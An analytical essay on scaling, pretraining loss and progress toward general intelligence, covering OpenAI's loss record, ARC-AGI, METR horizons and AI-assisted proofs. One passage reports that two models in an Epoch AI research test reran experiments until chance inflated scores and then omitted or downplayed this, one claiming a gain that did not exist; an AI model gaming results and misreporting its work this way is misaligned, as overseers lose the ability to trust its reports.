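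GPT-4.5 was also expensive. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, according to Helicone's *GPT 4.5 Released*. The output price was 15 times GPT-4o's. On release day, OpenAI said it wasn't sure it would keep offering the model to developers, because it had to balance serving current models against building new ones. It withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service within months.

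OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's parameter count. Fortune (2025) reports that outside experts put it as high as 4 or 5 trillion, which would be more than twice GPT-4's reported total. OpenAI also gave the model more data, changed its design and used new post-training methods, some of which relied on data from smaller models. The comparison with GPT-4o is therefore only a rough test of scale in general, and it can't separate the effect of parameters from that of training text.

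GPT-4.5 scores 138 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 126 for GPT-4. Ho and colleagues' results imply that ten times the training compute adds about 9 points. If GPT-4.5 took roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4, scale could explain most of the 12-point gain, which would mean that bigger training runs were still improving models. But better data and algorithms would then account for only about 3 points over two years, which is surprisingly little.

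### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of their training. All the figures are for base models. Here are some of them, with the typical probability that each model gave to the token that came next:

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 0.99 | 37% |
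| GPT-4 (2023) | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 0.876 | 42% |
| First models with major mathematical results (2026) | about 0.76 | 47% |

The last column is *e*^(−loss), a kind of average (the geometric mean) of the probabilities. GPT-1's figure on books was only about 5%, but much of the difference is due to the kind of text. Code follows strict rules and repeats itself, so it is easier to predict than a novel.

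An increase from 40% to 47% over more than three years is modest for a single token, but the probabilities multiply over a long passage. For 100 tokens of code, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the actual text a probability about 3 million times higher than a model with a loss of 0.91 does. The model with the lower loss has learned much more about how the code fits together, though this doesn't make it 3 million times more likely to write a working program, since many different programs would work.

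Most of the improvement came at the two ends of the period. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then changed very little until late 2025. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was barely ahead of GPT-4 almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was the exception during this plateau, with a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5, which was released 14 months after it. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and the loss soon fell below 0.8.

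OpenAI's models became much more capable during the plateau. GPT-5 scores 24 points more than GPT-4 on the ECI. If this sample of code is a fair test, pretraining can account for only a small part of this progress. Epoch AI dates the general acceleration in AI capabilities to about the same period. It notes that developers began to use more reinforcement learning, reasoning tokens and computation per answer within the same few months.

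The record is also little help in forecasting particular abilities. OpenAI can now say that its major mathematical results began at a loss of about 0.76, but nobody predicted that figure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about AI, said that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### Why a faster fall is surprising

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an even newer internal model that OpenAI had included in its chart.

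The ratio of seven is rough because the steeper line covers only about nine months and a few models. The shallower line averages the large improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the long plateau that followed, so the change in early 2026 would look sharper if the fit began with GPT-4.

Scaling laws predict that if compute grows by the same factor every year, a model's loss will fall by less each year. In Chinchilla's formula, a developer can reduce only the part of the loss above an irreducible minimum. With the corrected constants and the best balance of parameters and text, ten times the compute removes about a third of that part. If a model's loss starts 0.30 above the minimum, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers it by about 0.10, the second by 0.07 and the third by 0.04.

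More efficient training has the same effect as more compute, so the two can be combined into one quantity, often called effective compute. For the yearly fall in loss to become seven times as large, effective compute would have to grow at least seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale. A company that had been doubling it every year would have to multiply it by at least 128 every year instead.

OpenAI probably made a lot of progress during the plateau, since its research and hardware are unlikely to have improved that abruptly afterward. GPT-4o's loss was 0.904, slightly lower than GPT-4's, although GPT-4o almost certainly used far fewer parameters per token. OpenAI had clearly become better at pretraining, but it used the improvement to make a cheaper model with about the same loss. It also built reasoning models such as o1 and o3 without lowering the loss much. When OpenAI went back to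 training stronger base models, several years of improvements could show up within a few months.

### How much of the fall is due to size?

OpenAI hasn't published the parameter counts or training compute of the models in its record, so outsiders can't tell how much size contributed. Raschka takes the record as proof that pretraining isn't plateauing, but would like to see the loss plotted against training compute. That would show whether OpenAI lowered the loss by using more compute or by using it more efficiently.

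Larger models are a plausible cause of the rapid fall in OpenAI's loss. The chips that make it practical to serve models with many trillions of parameters became common only in 2026, around the time the fall began. GPT-4.5 is further evidence that size can lower loss, since it was OpenAI's largest model and had the lowest loss of its time. But GPT-4o matched GPT-4 with a much smaller network, so OpenAI must also have had good ways to lower loss without adding parameters.

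Better training methods could explain most of the fall in loss. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a small AI company, reports matching the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. The run cost about $500,000 and used about half as much compute as GPT-3. Magic then used ten times as much compute and got a lower loss than any open base model. If OpenAI made even part of such a gain between late 2025 and late 2026, it could have lowered its loss considerably with models of the same size. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

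The training text may have changed too. Raschka suggests that some gains in pretraining come from decisions such as how much code to include. Since OpenAI measures loss on code, training on more code should lower the measured loss even if the model gets no better at predicting anything else.

These causes probably worked together. For example, a company that trains more efficiently can afford a larger model on the same budget. Efficiency was probably the larger factor at Anthropic, since Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent progress. That may not be true of OpenAI.

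### The same loss with a much higher score

In reply to Pachocki, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Each company tests its models on its own code, so the two sets of losses can't be compared directly, though the slopes can. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes later, so the curve doesn't include whatever it adds.

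Kaplan compares loss with an index of ability called AECI. It appears to be Anthropic's version of the ECI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both, and scores for other models that appear on both scales are within about two points of each other. oaoage gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss of the base model | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
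| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting code, but o3 scores 22 points higher. OpenAI made that gain with reinforcement learning, longer answers and other changes after pretraining. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than either of them and scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, a substantial gain but less than half of o3's. Anthropic's scores also rose with little change in loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

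In early 2025, then, a developer could gain more from teaching an existing base model to reason than from a much bigger pretraining run. This is good evidence that scaling up pretraining was not the best use of the next dollar at that time. It is weaker evidence about later years. The first rounds of reinforcement learning may have been unusually productive, because OpenAI had hardly trained its models to reason before o1 and there were probably many easy improvements to make.

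The table also can't show what happens when a developer does both. OpenAI expected models like GPT-4.5 to be "an even stronger foundation" for reasoning. That is plausible because a stronger base model can learn from harder problems. If a lower loss makes later training more productive, some of a reasoning model's gains come from its pretraining. Comparing models with the same loss would miss that contribution.

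### Nineteen open models

A few models from two companies are weak evidence for a general conclusion. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Anyone can download the base models, so Ivanov could measure each one's loss directly. The sample excludes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was too big for the available machine.

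Ivanov then fitted a formula of this kind:

ECI score = *a* − *b* × loss + *c* × release date

Here *b* is the benefit of a lower loss among models released at the same time, and *c* is how much scores rise each year among models with the same loss. The estimated value of *c* is 6.9 points a year (margin of error 4.8 to 9.0). The scores of the best open-weight models rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Scores at a fixed loss therefore rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (range 35% to 75%).

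On this estimate, a new model would score about 10 points higher than one released 18 months earlier with the same loss. Those points would have come from better post-training and longer answers, and perhaps from training on the answers of stronger models. The other half of the progress accompanied falling loss. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the 19 scores, so better prediction is still associated with higher ability, even among models trained heavily to reason.

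A correlation like this doesn't prove that lower loss caused the higher scores. A company that is good at pretraining is probably also good at post-training, so some of the effect that the formula assigns to low loss would really come from better post-training. The formula also adds the two effects together, so it can't represent a case in which reinforcement learning works better on a stronger base model. The half associated with falling loss isn't all due to size, because developers can also lower loss with more text or better methods.

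Progress at a fixed loss seems to have been faster at the leading closed companies in 2024 and early 2025. Claude Sonnet gained 10 points in about eight months between versions 3.5 and 3.7, or 15 points a year. OpenAI's models gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 in less than a year. Those periods include the change from models that answered immediately to models that reasoned first. Every model in Ivanov's sample already reasoned, so the study covers only progress after that change.

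### Are the losses a fair measure?

The loss figures depend on how a model splits text into tokens. OpenAI used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and one of about 200,000 for GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually covers the same text with fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Suppose a file is 1,000 tokens long in the old vocabulary and 950 in the new one. If a model predicted the whole file exactly as well as before, its loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 0.96.

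thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this change. If it doesn't, GPT-4o was a bigger improvement on GPT-4 than the chart suggests, and the plateau was less flat. The change can't easily explain the rapid fall in 2026, though. For that, OpenAI would have had to go back to shorter tokens, and there is no sign that it did. Ivanov avoided the problem by adjusting every loss so that it doesn't depend on the vocabulary.

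The choice of test text is a more serious problem. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of how the company measured it, and has pointed out that developers now train their models on more code. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. This matters less for comparing models than for measuring any one of them, since an unusually easy or hard file affects all the models in much the same way. But a small sample from a single company may reflect a narrow set of programming habits, and a model could get better at predicting those without getting better at much else.

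Ivanov checked whether code gives a misleading picture by measuring loss on nine collections of text, all written after the models' training data ended. The collections fell into three groups: code, web pages and miscellaneous material. Losses on the three groups rose and fell together across the 19 models, and the main result hardly changed with the choice of group. The agreement was sometimes weaker on individual collections.

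This is reassuring about open models, but it doesn't fully answer Ord. Ivanov's largest model has over a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, and a difference that big will affect predictions of every kind of text. OpenAI's newest models may differ much less in size and more in how much code they were trained on. Only OpenAI could settle the question, by publishing the same models' losses on ordinary prose.

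A rough calculation gives some support to Ord's suspicion. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. At that rate, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year, but Epoch AI estimates that the leading models are improving by 14 to 17 points a year. Part of the gap could be because GPT-4.5 also had better post-training than GPT-4o, or because each reduction in loss now adds fewer points. But the gap would also make sense if OpenAI's models were improving faster at predicting OpenAI's code than at anything else.

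Companies could also manipulate their losses. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text with a Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. According to oaoage, Kaplan makes the more practical point that a company can shift its loss by changing how it arranges the training or formats the test.

OpenAI had little reason to make its past models look worse than they were, so this objection hardly affects its published record. It would matter a lot if companies agreed to keep their models' loss above a certain level until they could show that the models were safe, as OpenAI has proposed, because they would then benefit from reporting a high loss. Even honest companies could continue to improve their models through reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might be more dangerous. If Ivanov's results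 hold for closed models, such a limit could slow progress by at most about half.

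## How close to general intelligence are the models of 2026?

The best models of 2026 match or beat skilled people at many tasks whose answers a computer can check, including some of the hardest problems in mathematics. They are weaker at work that depends on judgment, and they still don't retain what they learn from experience. They nevertheless meet some looser definitions of general intelligence. On most of the measures, a clear effect of model size is hard to find.

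### Ten areas of cognition

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divide human cognition into ten areas, following a well-tested psychological theory called Cattell-Horn-Carroll. Each area is worth 10 points, and a system as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult would score 100. They scored two models in October 2025:

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
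| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Sight | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Storage means retaining new information, as a person does after a week in a new job. Both models scored zero because their parameters stay fixed after training.

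Size probably explains little of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4. Ten of the points are for sight and hearing, which a model acquires by training on images and sound. Thirteen are for mathematics and reasoning, where reinforcement learning has helped most. General knowledge, which depends heavily on total parameters, rose by only one point, though GPT-4 was already within two points of the maximum. OpenAI also used less compute to train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5.

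A score of 57 doesn't mean GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI. As Aguilera Briones points out, the psychological theory doesn't specify how to weight or combine the areas. Adding the scores lets a strong area make up for a weak one. A geometric mean multiplies them, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero because they scored zero on storage. Leaving out sight and hearing would raise GPT-4 to 34% but GPT-5 only to 59%.

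### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

Chollet's puzzle test, now called ARC-AGI, checks whether a system can work out a rule from a few examples. One puzzle shows several pairs of small grids. The first grid in each pair has green outlines on a black background. The second is the same except that every closed outline is filled with yellow, while outlines with a gap stay empty. The solver then gets a new grid of green outlines and has to produce its partner. Two people who tried a hidden set of puzzles from the first version scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on an annual contest based on the test.

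For years, bigger training runs barely raised scores. GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o, four years later, scored 5%. Then in December 2024 Chollet announced that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 76%, or 88% in an extremely expensive run that used 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. This didn't give the model the answers to the hidden puzzles, but it could have taught it what sort of rule to look for.

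A much smaller network has also done well on the first version. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, gave its top paper award for 2025 to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a network of about 7 million parameters that scores about 45%. The network is a seventeenth the size of GPT-1 and scores nine times as high as GPT-4o. It works by repeatedly revising its answer. But it is a specialized puzzle solver that can't hold a conversation or write a contract, so a network can get a respectable score on these puzzles without being large or general.

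The second version is harder. At least two members of the public solved every puzzle in it, though between two and ten people tried each one, so a typical person could score well below 100%. The best entry in the 2025 contest, which limited computation, scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize lists much higher scores for the large models of 2026:

| Model | Total parameters | First version | Second version |
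|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 87.5% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 89.0% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 90.5% | 61.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 94.5% | 60.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not published | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| GPT-6.2 | not published | 98.5% | 95.8% |

If DeepSeek's updates kept their original sizes, the three larger open models differ tenfold in parameters but score almost the same on the second version. The smallest model scores lower, perhaps partly because of its size. The closed models score far higher, and their sizes are secret, so extra parameters could account for some of that lead. Among the open models, though, something other than size is keeping the scores near 60%.

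### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by trying things. In one game, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and GPT-6.2 has since reached 100%.

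The near-perfect score depends on how the model's memory works during a game. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% for Astra under those conditions. Astra reached 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed older material. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official set-up, and OpenAI complained that the test discarded the model's reasoning. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize wanted the same conditions for every company, while OpenAI argued that no benchmark measures a model apart from the software around it.

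OpenAI has a point, since a human player doesn't forget the last train of thought after every move. But the standard set-up is a fairer measure of progress between models, and the rise there from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months is still remarkable. You can also learn little from a parameter count here, since the same Astra network scored 17.5% in the standard set-up at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum.

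ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on efficiency, measured by the number of actions a player needs. It tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. With OpenAI's software, Astra needed fewer actions than that baseline on 96% of levels. This comes close to what Chollet means by intelligence, because a player who needs fewer actions is learning from less experience.

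However, the action count leaves out what a system knew beforehand, which Chollet's definition also counts. A company could train a model on thousands of similar games, and outsiders can't tell how much of this OpenAI did. Running a model on the games is also expensive. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, enough for nearly 1,500 such attempts.

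### Tasks that take days

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. For the best models, it was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about 4 minutes for GPT-4 on METR's earlier tasks. They estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

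The growth rate is more dependable than the horizon. METR treats its estimates of how long people need for each task as exact, although some rest on one or two attempts or on an educated guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would put the newest one between about 12 and 62 hours.

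A more serious objection is that METR's tasks differ from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. But a large gap is plausible, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and definite answers, while much office work depends on unwritten context.

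### Mathematics

The strongest evidence for the models of 2026 comes from mathematics. In September an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. The article also mentions rumours about the proof's origins, all of which OpenAI denied. In October Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) described how AI proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis and human experts managed to work through the proof.

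A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved it, along with a generalization to a family of related functions, in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. No conventional paper explains the proof, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls it unreadable to humans.

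Almost no mathematician could match these results, so the claim that language models only recombine what people have written is no longer tenable. The Riemann proof was a joint effort, though. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge says he directed the search, starting with a simpler case and then moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a key suggestion towards the end. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a computer can check the proofs.

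It isn't clear how much size contributed, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how large these models are.

### Judgment and open-ended research

METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the likely reason: reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

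Epoch AI tested two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers picked a recent post-training method, invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They chose models whose training data predated the method. Each model got 3,000 hours of time on graphics chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. The researchers then compared each model's improvement with that of the human method.

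Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if we ignore how much its technique slowed training. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although its write-up claimed one. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned the reruns and Sol's left them out, so a person would have to check everything the models reported.

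Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better, but still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, without citing a source for it. Coming up with ideas is therefore only part of the difficulty, since the models also struggled to carry out one that was probably in their training data.

The test covers a single invention, and Epoch AI chose one that had worked. Most human ideas for better training methods fail too, so a typical researcher with the same budget might also have found nothing. However, another benchmark, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), reports a similar result. Five models, given 12 hours to design and run their own experiments, all fell below the target on a set of 25 machine-learning research challenges.

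Models can speed up research a great deal without being able to do it alone. METR found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that AI's contribution to the research probably caused more than half of the acceleration.

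### Who says that general intelligence has arrived?

Brockman and Huang said in September 2026 that AGI was here, but neither gave a definition that the year's results could be checked against. Under Agüera y Arcas's loose definition, the first large language models already qualified. So although the results of 2026 are impressive, they do not settle whether AGI has arrived.

ARC Prize disagrees, despite the nearly perfect scores on its own test. It defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". It calls Astra's result a major milestone but says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither. ARC Prize took the same position when it launched ARC-AGI-3, saying that mastering the games wouldn't prove that a system was AGI.

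The models of 2026 probably don't meet the standard in OpenAI's charter, outperforming people at most economically valuable work. They can outperform people at a growing share of programming and mathematics, but Naam's figures suggest that they handle much shorter tasks in everyday work, even at the companies that build them. A definition based on the abilities of a well-educated adult is also hard to satisfy while a model can't retain what it learns. An adult who had formed no lasting memories since leaving school could still be brilliant at mathematics, but would struggle to hold most jobs.

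## Could more scale alone produce general intelligence?

Bigger pretraining runs alone probably won't produce general intelligence at a price any company could pay. It is much less clear whether scaling up every part of today's full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning and long reasoning, could do so. People often confuse the two approaches, treating the failures of pretraining as evidence against the full recipe, or the successes of the full recipe as evidence for pretraining alone.

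### Why predicting text might require understanding it

The best-known case for scale is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, dated the day the GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have a simple design that works at any size, they need only train ever larger networks on varied data, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well at so many tasks.

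Branwen explains why this might work by following a model that learns to predict English one character at a time. At first it guesses at random and needs 8 bits per character, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Once it learns that "e" is common and that a space comes every five characters or so, it needs about 5. Learning to spell brings this down to 3 or 4, and at about 2 bits its sentences start to make sense. People need roughly 0.7. After the model has learned grammar, it still makes mistakes such as predicting that ice cream in a freezer will melt, or letting a dead character speak ten sentences later. To avoid them, it has to learn that freezers keep food frozen and that dead people don't speak.

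These mistakes are obvious to a reader but barely affect the loss. If a sentence introduces a woman called Janelle and the model then picks "he" or "she" at random, that adds one bit of loss, or 0.014 bits per character over a 70-character sentence. Branwen concludes that the last bits of loss are the most valuable, because they are where reasoning matters.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, made the same argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023. He said that to predict the next token well, a model has to understand the reality that produced it, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who wrote the text. He also denied that imitation limits a model to human ability, arguing that a good enough predictor could work out what an unusually wise person would do, even if no such person existed. In a talk published by Stanford eCorner (2023),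 he described accurate prediction as the way to "operationalize understanding".

According to Weights & Biases, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team explained this in terms of compression, arguing that a model that predicts unseen text well must have learned structure that allows a shorter description of the text. Pachocki's proposal to measure progress by loss relies on much the same idea.

### What the bitter lesson supports

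The other classic argument comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped only at first. Simpler methods that used far more computation eventually overtook these programs. When a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, most computer chess researchers were dismayed, because they had been trying to capture how people understand the game.

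Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" supports inventing better ways to learn as much as buying more chips, though many people cite it as a reason to build bigger language models. Sutton credits search and learning, the two methods that seem to benefit from any amount of computation, and never mentions the size of a network. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, he says that AI needs sophisticated algorithms, provided that they scale with computation.

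Sutton has come to see language models as both a good and a bad example of his lesson. Applying computation to the internet improved them enormously, but they learned human knowledge from it, and the supply of that knowledge is limited. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He estimates that fluent language makes up 20% to 25% of intelligence, but doesn't explain how he got that figure. He also has a stake in the question because he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn from experience.

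In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Patel suggested starting with a language model and then letting it learn from experience. Pretraining would give the model a decent chance of getting some answers right, and reinforcement learning could build on those. Sutton replied that nothing in principle rules this out, but that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get locked into it. When Patel brought up success in mathematics, Sutton said that a machine can calculate the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn the consequences of an action in the world.

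DeepSeek's R1-Zero worked much as Patel described, and the mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to call the approach a dead end. But those results don't test Sutton's claims about the world outside mathematics.

### Where the argument is weakest

A blogger who signs as nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, sets out the argument from prediction as a series of premises. In slightly simplified form:

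1. Developers can keep lowering the loss by adding computing power and text.
2. The loss can keep falling until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in human writing would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Abilities improve quickly enough as the loss falls for an affordable increase in scale to matter.

If all four premises are true, an affordable language model will reach general intelligence. The third is hard to fault, though it sounds extravagant. Human writing includes mathematics textbooks and debates between leading economists, and a model that couldn't produce these would also predict them less well than it could. nost accepts the first three premises and doubts only the last. If most of the abilities people care about appear only with the last small reduction in loss, the argument has no practical use, even though it is sound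 in principle.

Chinchilla's scaling law gives a rough estimate of how far scaling could still reduce a model's loss. On the corrected fit, a dense model with GPT-4's reported active parameters and training tokens would have a loss about 0.083 above the irreducible minimum. The table shows what it would take to remove part of that gap, assuming 20 tokens per parameter and using the leaked cost estimate of $63 million for GPT-4's training run.

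| | Removing half the gap | Removing nine-tenths of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, relative to GPT-4 | 50 times | 400,000 times |
| Parameters (dense) | 3 trillion | 270 trillion |
| Training tokens | 60 trillion | 5,400 trillion |
| Cost | $3 billion | $25 trillion |

A large AI company could afford the left-hand column, but nobody could afford the right-hand one, which would also require about thirteen times as much text as the web can supply, even with repetition. These figures extrapolate a long way from models with at most 16 billion parameters, so only their rough size is meaningful. No one knows how much of the gap a model has to close to be generally intelligent, so no one knows whether the budget required would be ordinary or impossible.

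In the original essay, Branwen worried that the necessary training might take more text than exists, and the argument felt to him "too much like a magic trick". He was persuaded because GPT-3 was so much better than GPT-2.

nost thought that evidence was weaker than it looked. A larger model is better at guessing what a prompt is asking for, so its score can rise even if its underlying ability doesn't. BERT-Large, a network 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most of the same tasks after fine-tuning. This was a fair complaint about GPT-3, but it is hard to extend to GPT-4, which passed professional exams that no fine-tuned small model of the time could have attempted.

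*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen's 2022 follow-up, gives a reason to think that models learn to reason late. Facts constantly help a model predict text, while correct reasoning helps only rarely. A model will therefore memorize an enormous number of facts before learning to reason becomes worthwhile. GPT-4.5 fits this explanation fairly well, since it beat o3-mini on facts but lost to it in mathematics.

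### Can anyone forecast abilities from loss?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected to the argument on different grounds in "AI Scaling Myths", an essay of June 2024. New Savanna's *Problems with so-called AI scaling laws* (2024) reproduces part of the essay's introduction, which calls the apparent predictability of scaling a misunderstanding of the research. Scaling laws describe a model's loss, and no comparable law covers what a model can do, so nobody can extend even a regular trend in loss to general intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would produce it.

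The best reply is that broad measures of ability have also been fairly regular. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have both risen steadily enough to allow useful short-term forecasts. Extrapolating either trend in 2024 would have correctly suggested that models would be much more capable by 2026, although nobody could have said which mathematical problems they would solve.

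But much besides scale changed over the period those trends cover. OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in pretraining loss, so Narayanan and Kapoor were right that loss doesn't determine ability. That also counts against using a flat loss curve to predict stagnation.

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor describe how, in late 2024, the industry lost faith in ever larger models within about a month, after three news reports of disappointing results. They thought it was too early to declare model scaling dead, and OpenAI's falling losses in 2026 support that view.

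By 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor were raising a different objection. They argue that AGI isn't a clear threshold and that AI's effects will depend on how it spreads through the economy over many years (summarized in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). If so, it matters less whether scale leads to AGI, though it could still matter a great deal whether scale produces systems that can do most people's work.

### The price of each gain

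Each equal improvement from scale requires a multiple of the compute used for the last one. Ho and colleagues' estimate from Meta's Llama models implies that ten times the training compute adds about 9 points to the ECI. GPT-4 scores 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162. A developer would have needed about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, or 2 × 10²⁹ operations, to gain those 36 points by scale alone. The estimate is so uncertain that the true multiple could be anywhere from about 1,000 to more than 100,000.

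Nobody has increased scale that much. Even the guess of 10²⁷ training operations for Anthropic's largest models is less than 50 times GPT-4's total, so companies must have made most of their progress since GPT-4 in other ways.

One could reply, much as Altman does, that the value of each gain rises too. METR's time horizon has grown roughly 400-fold since GPT-4, though on different tasks. If a model that can work on a project for days is worth hundreds of times as much as one that can work for minutes, a modest rise in the index could justify a huge rise in cost.

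A developer can also wait for research to reduce the compute it needs. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, 15 months of research has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. Much of that reduction may depend on training at large scale, so research and scale aren't cleanly separable, but a developer that relies on it is no longer relying on scale alone. Without new ideas, logarithmic returns make large gains from scale very expensive, though they don't limit what scale can eventually do.

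### A model of the physical world

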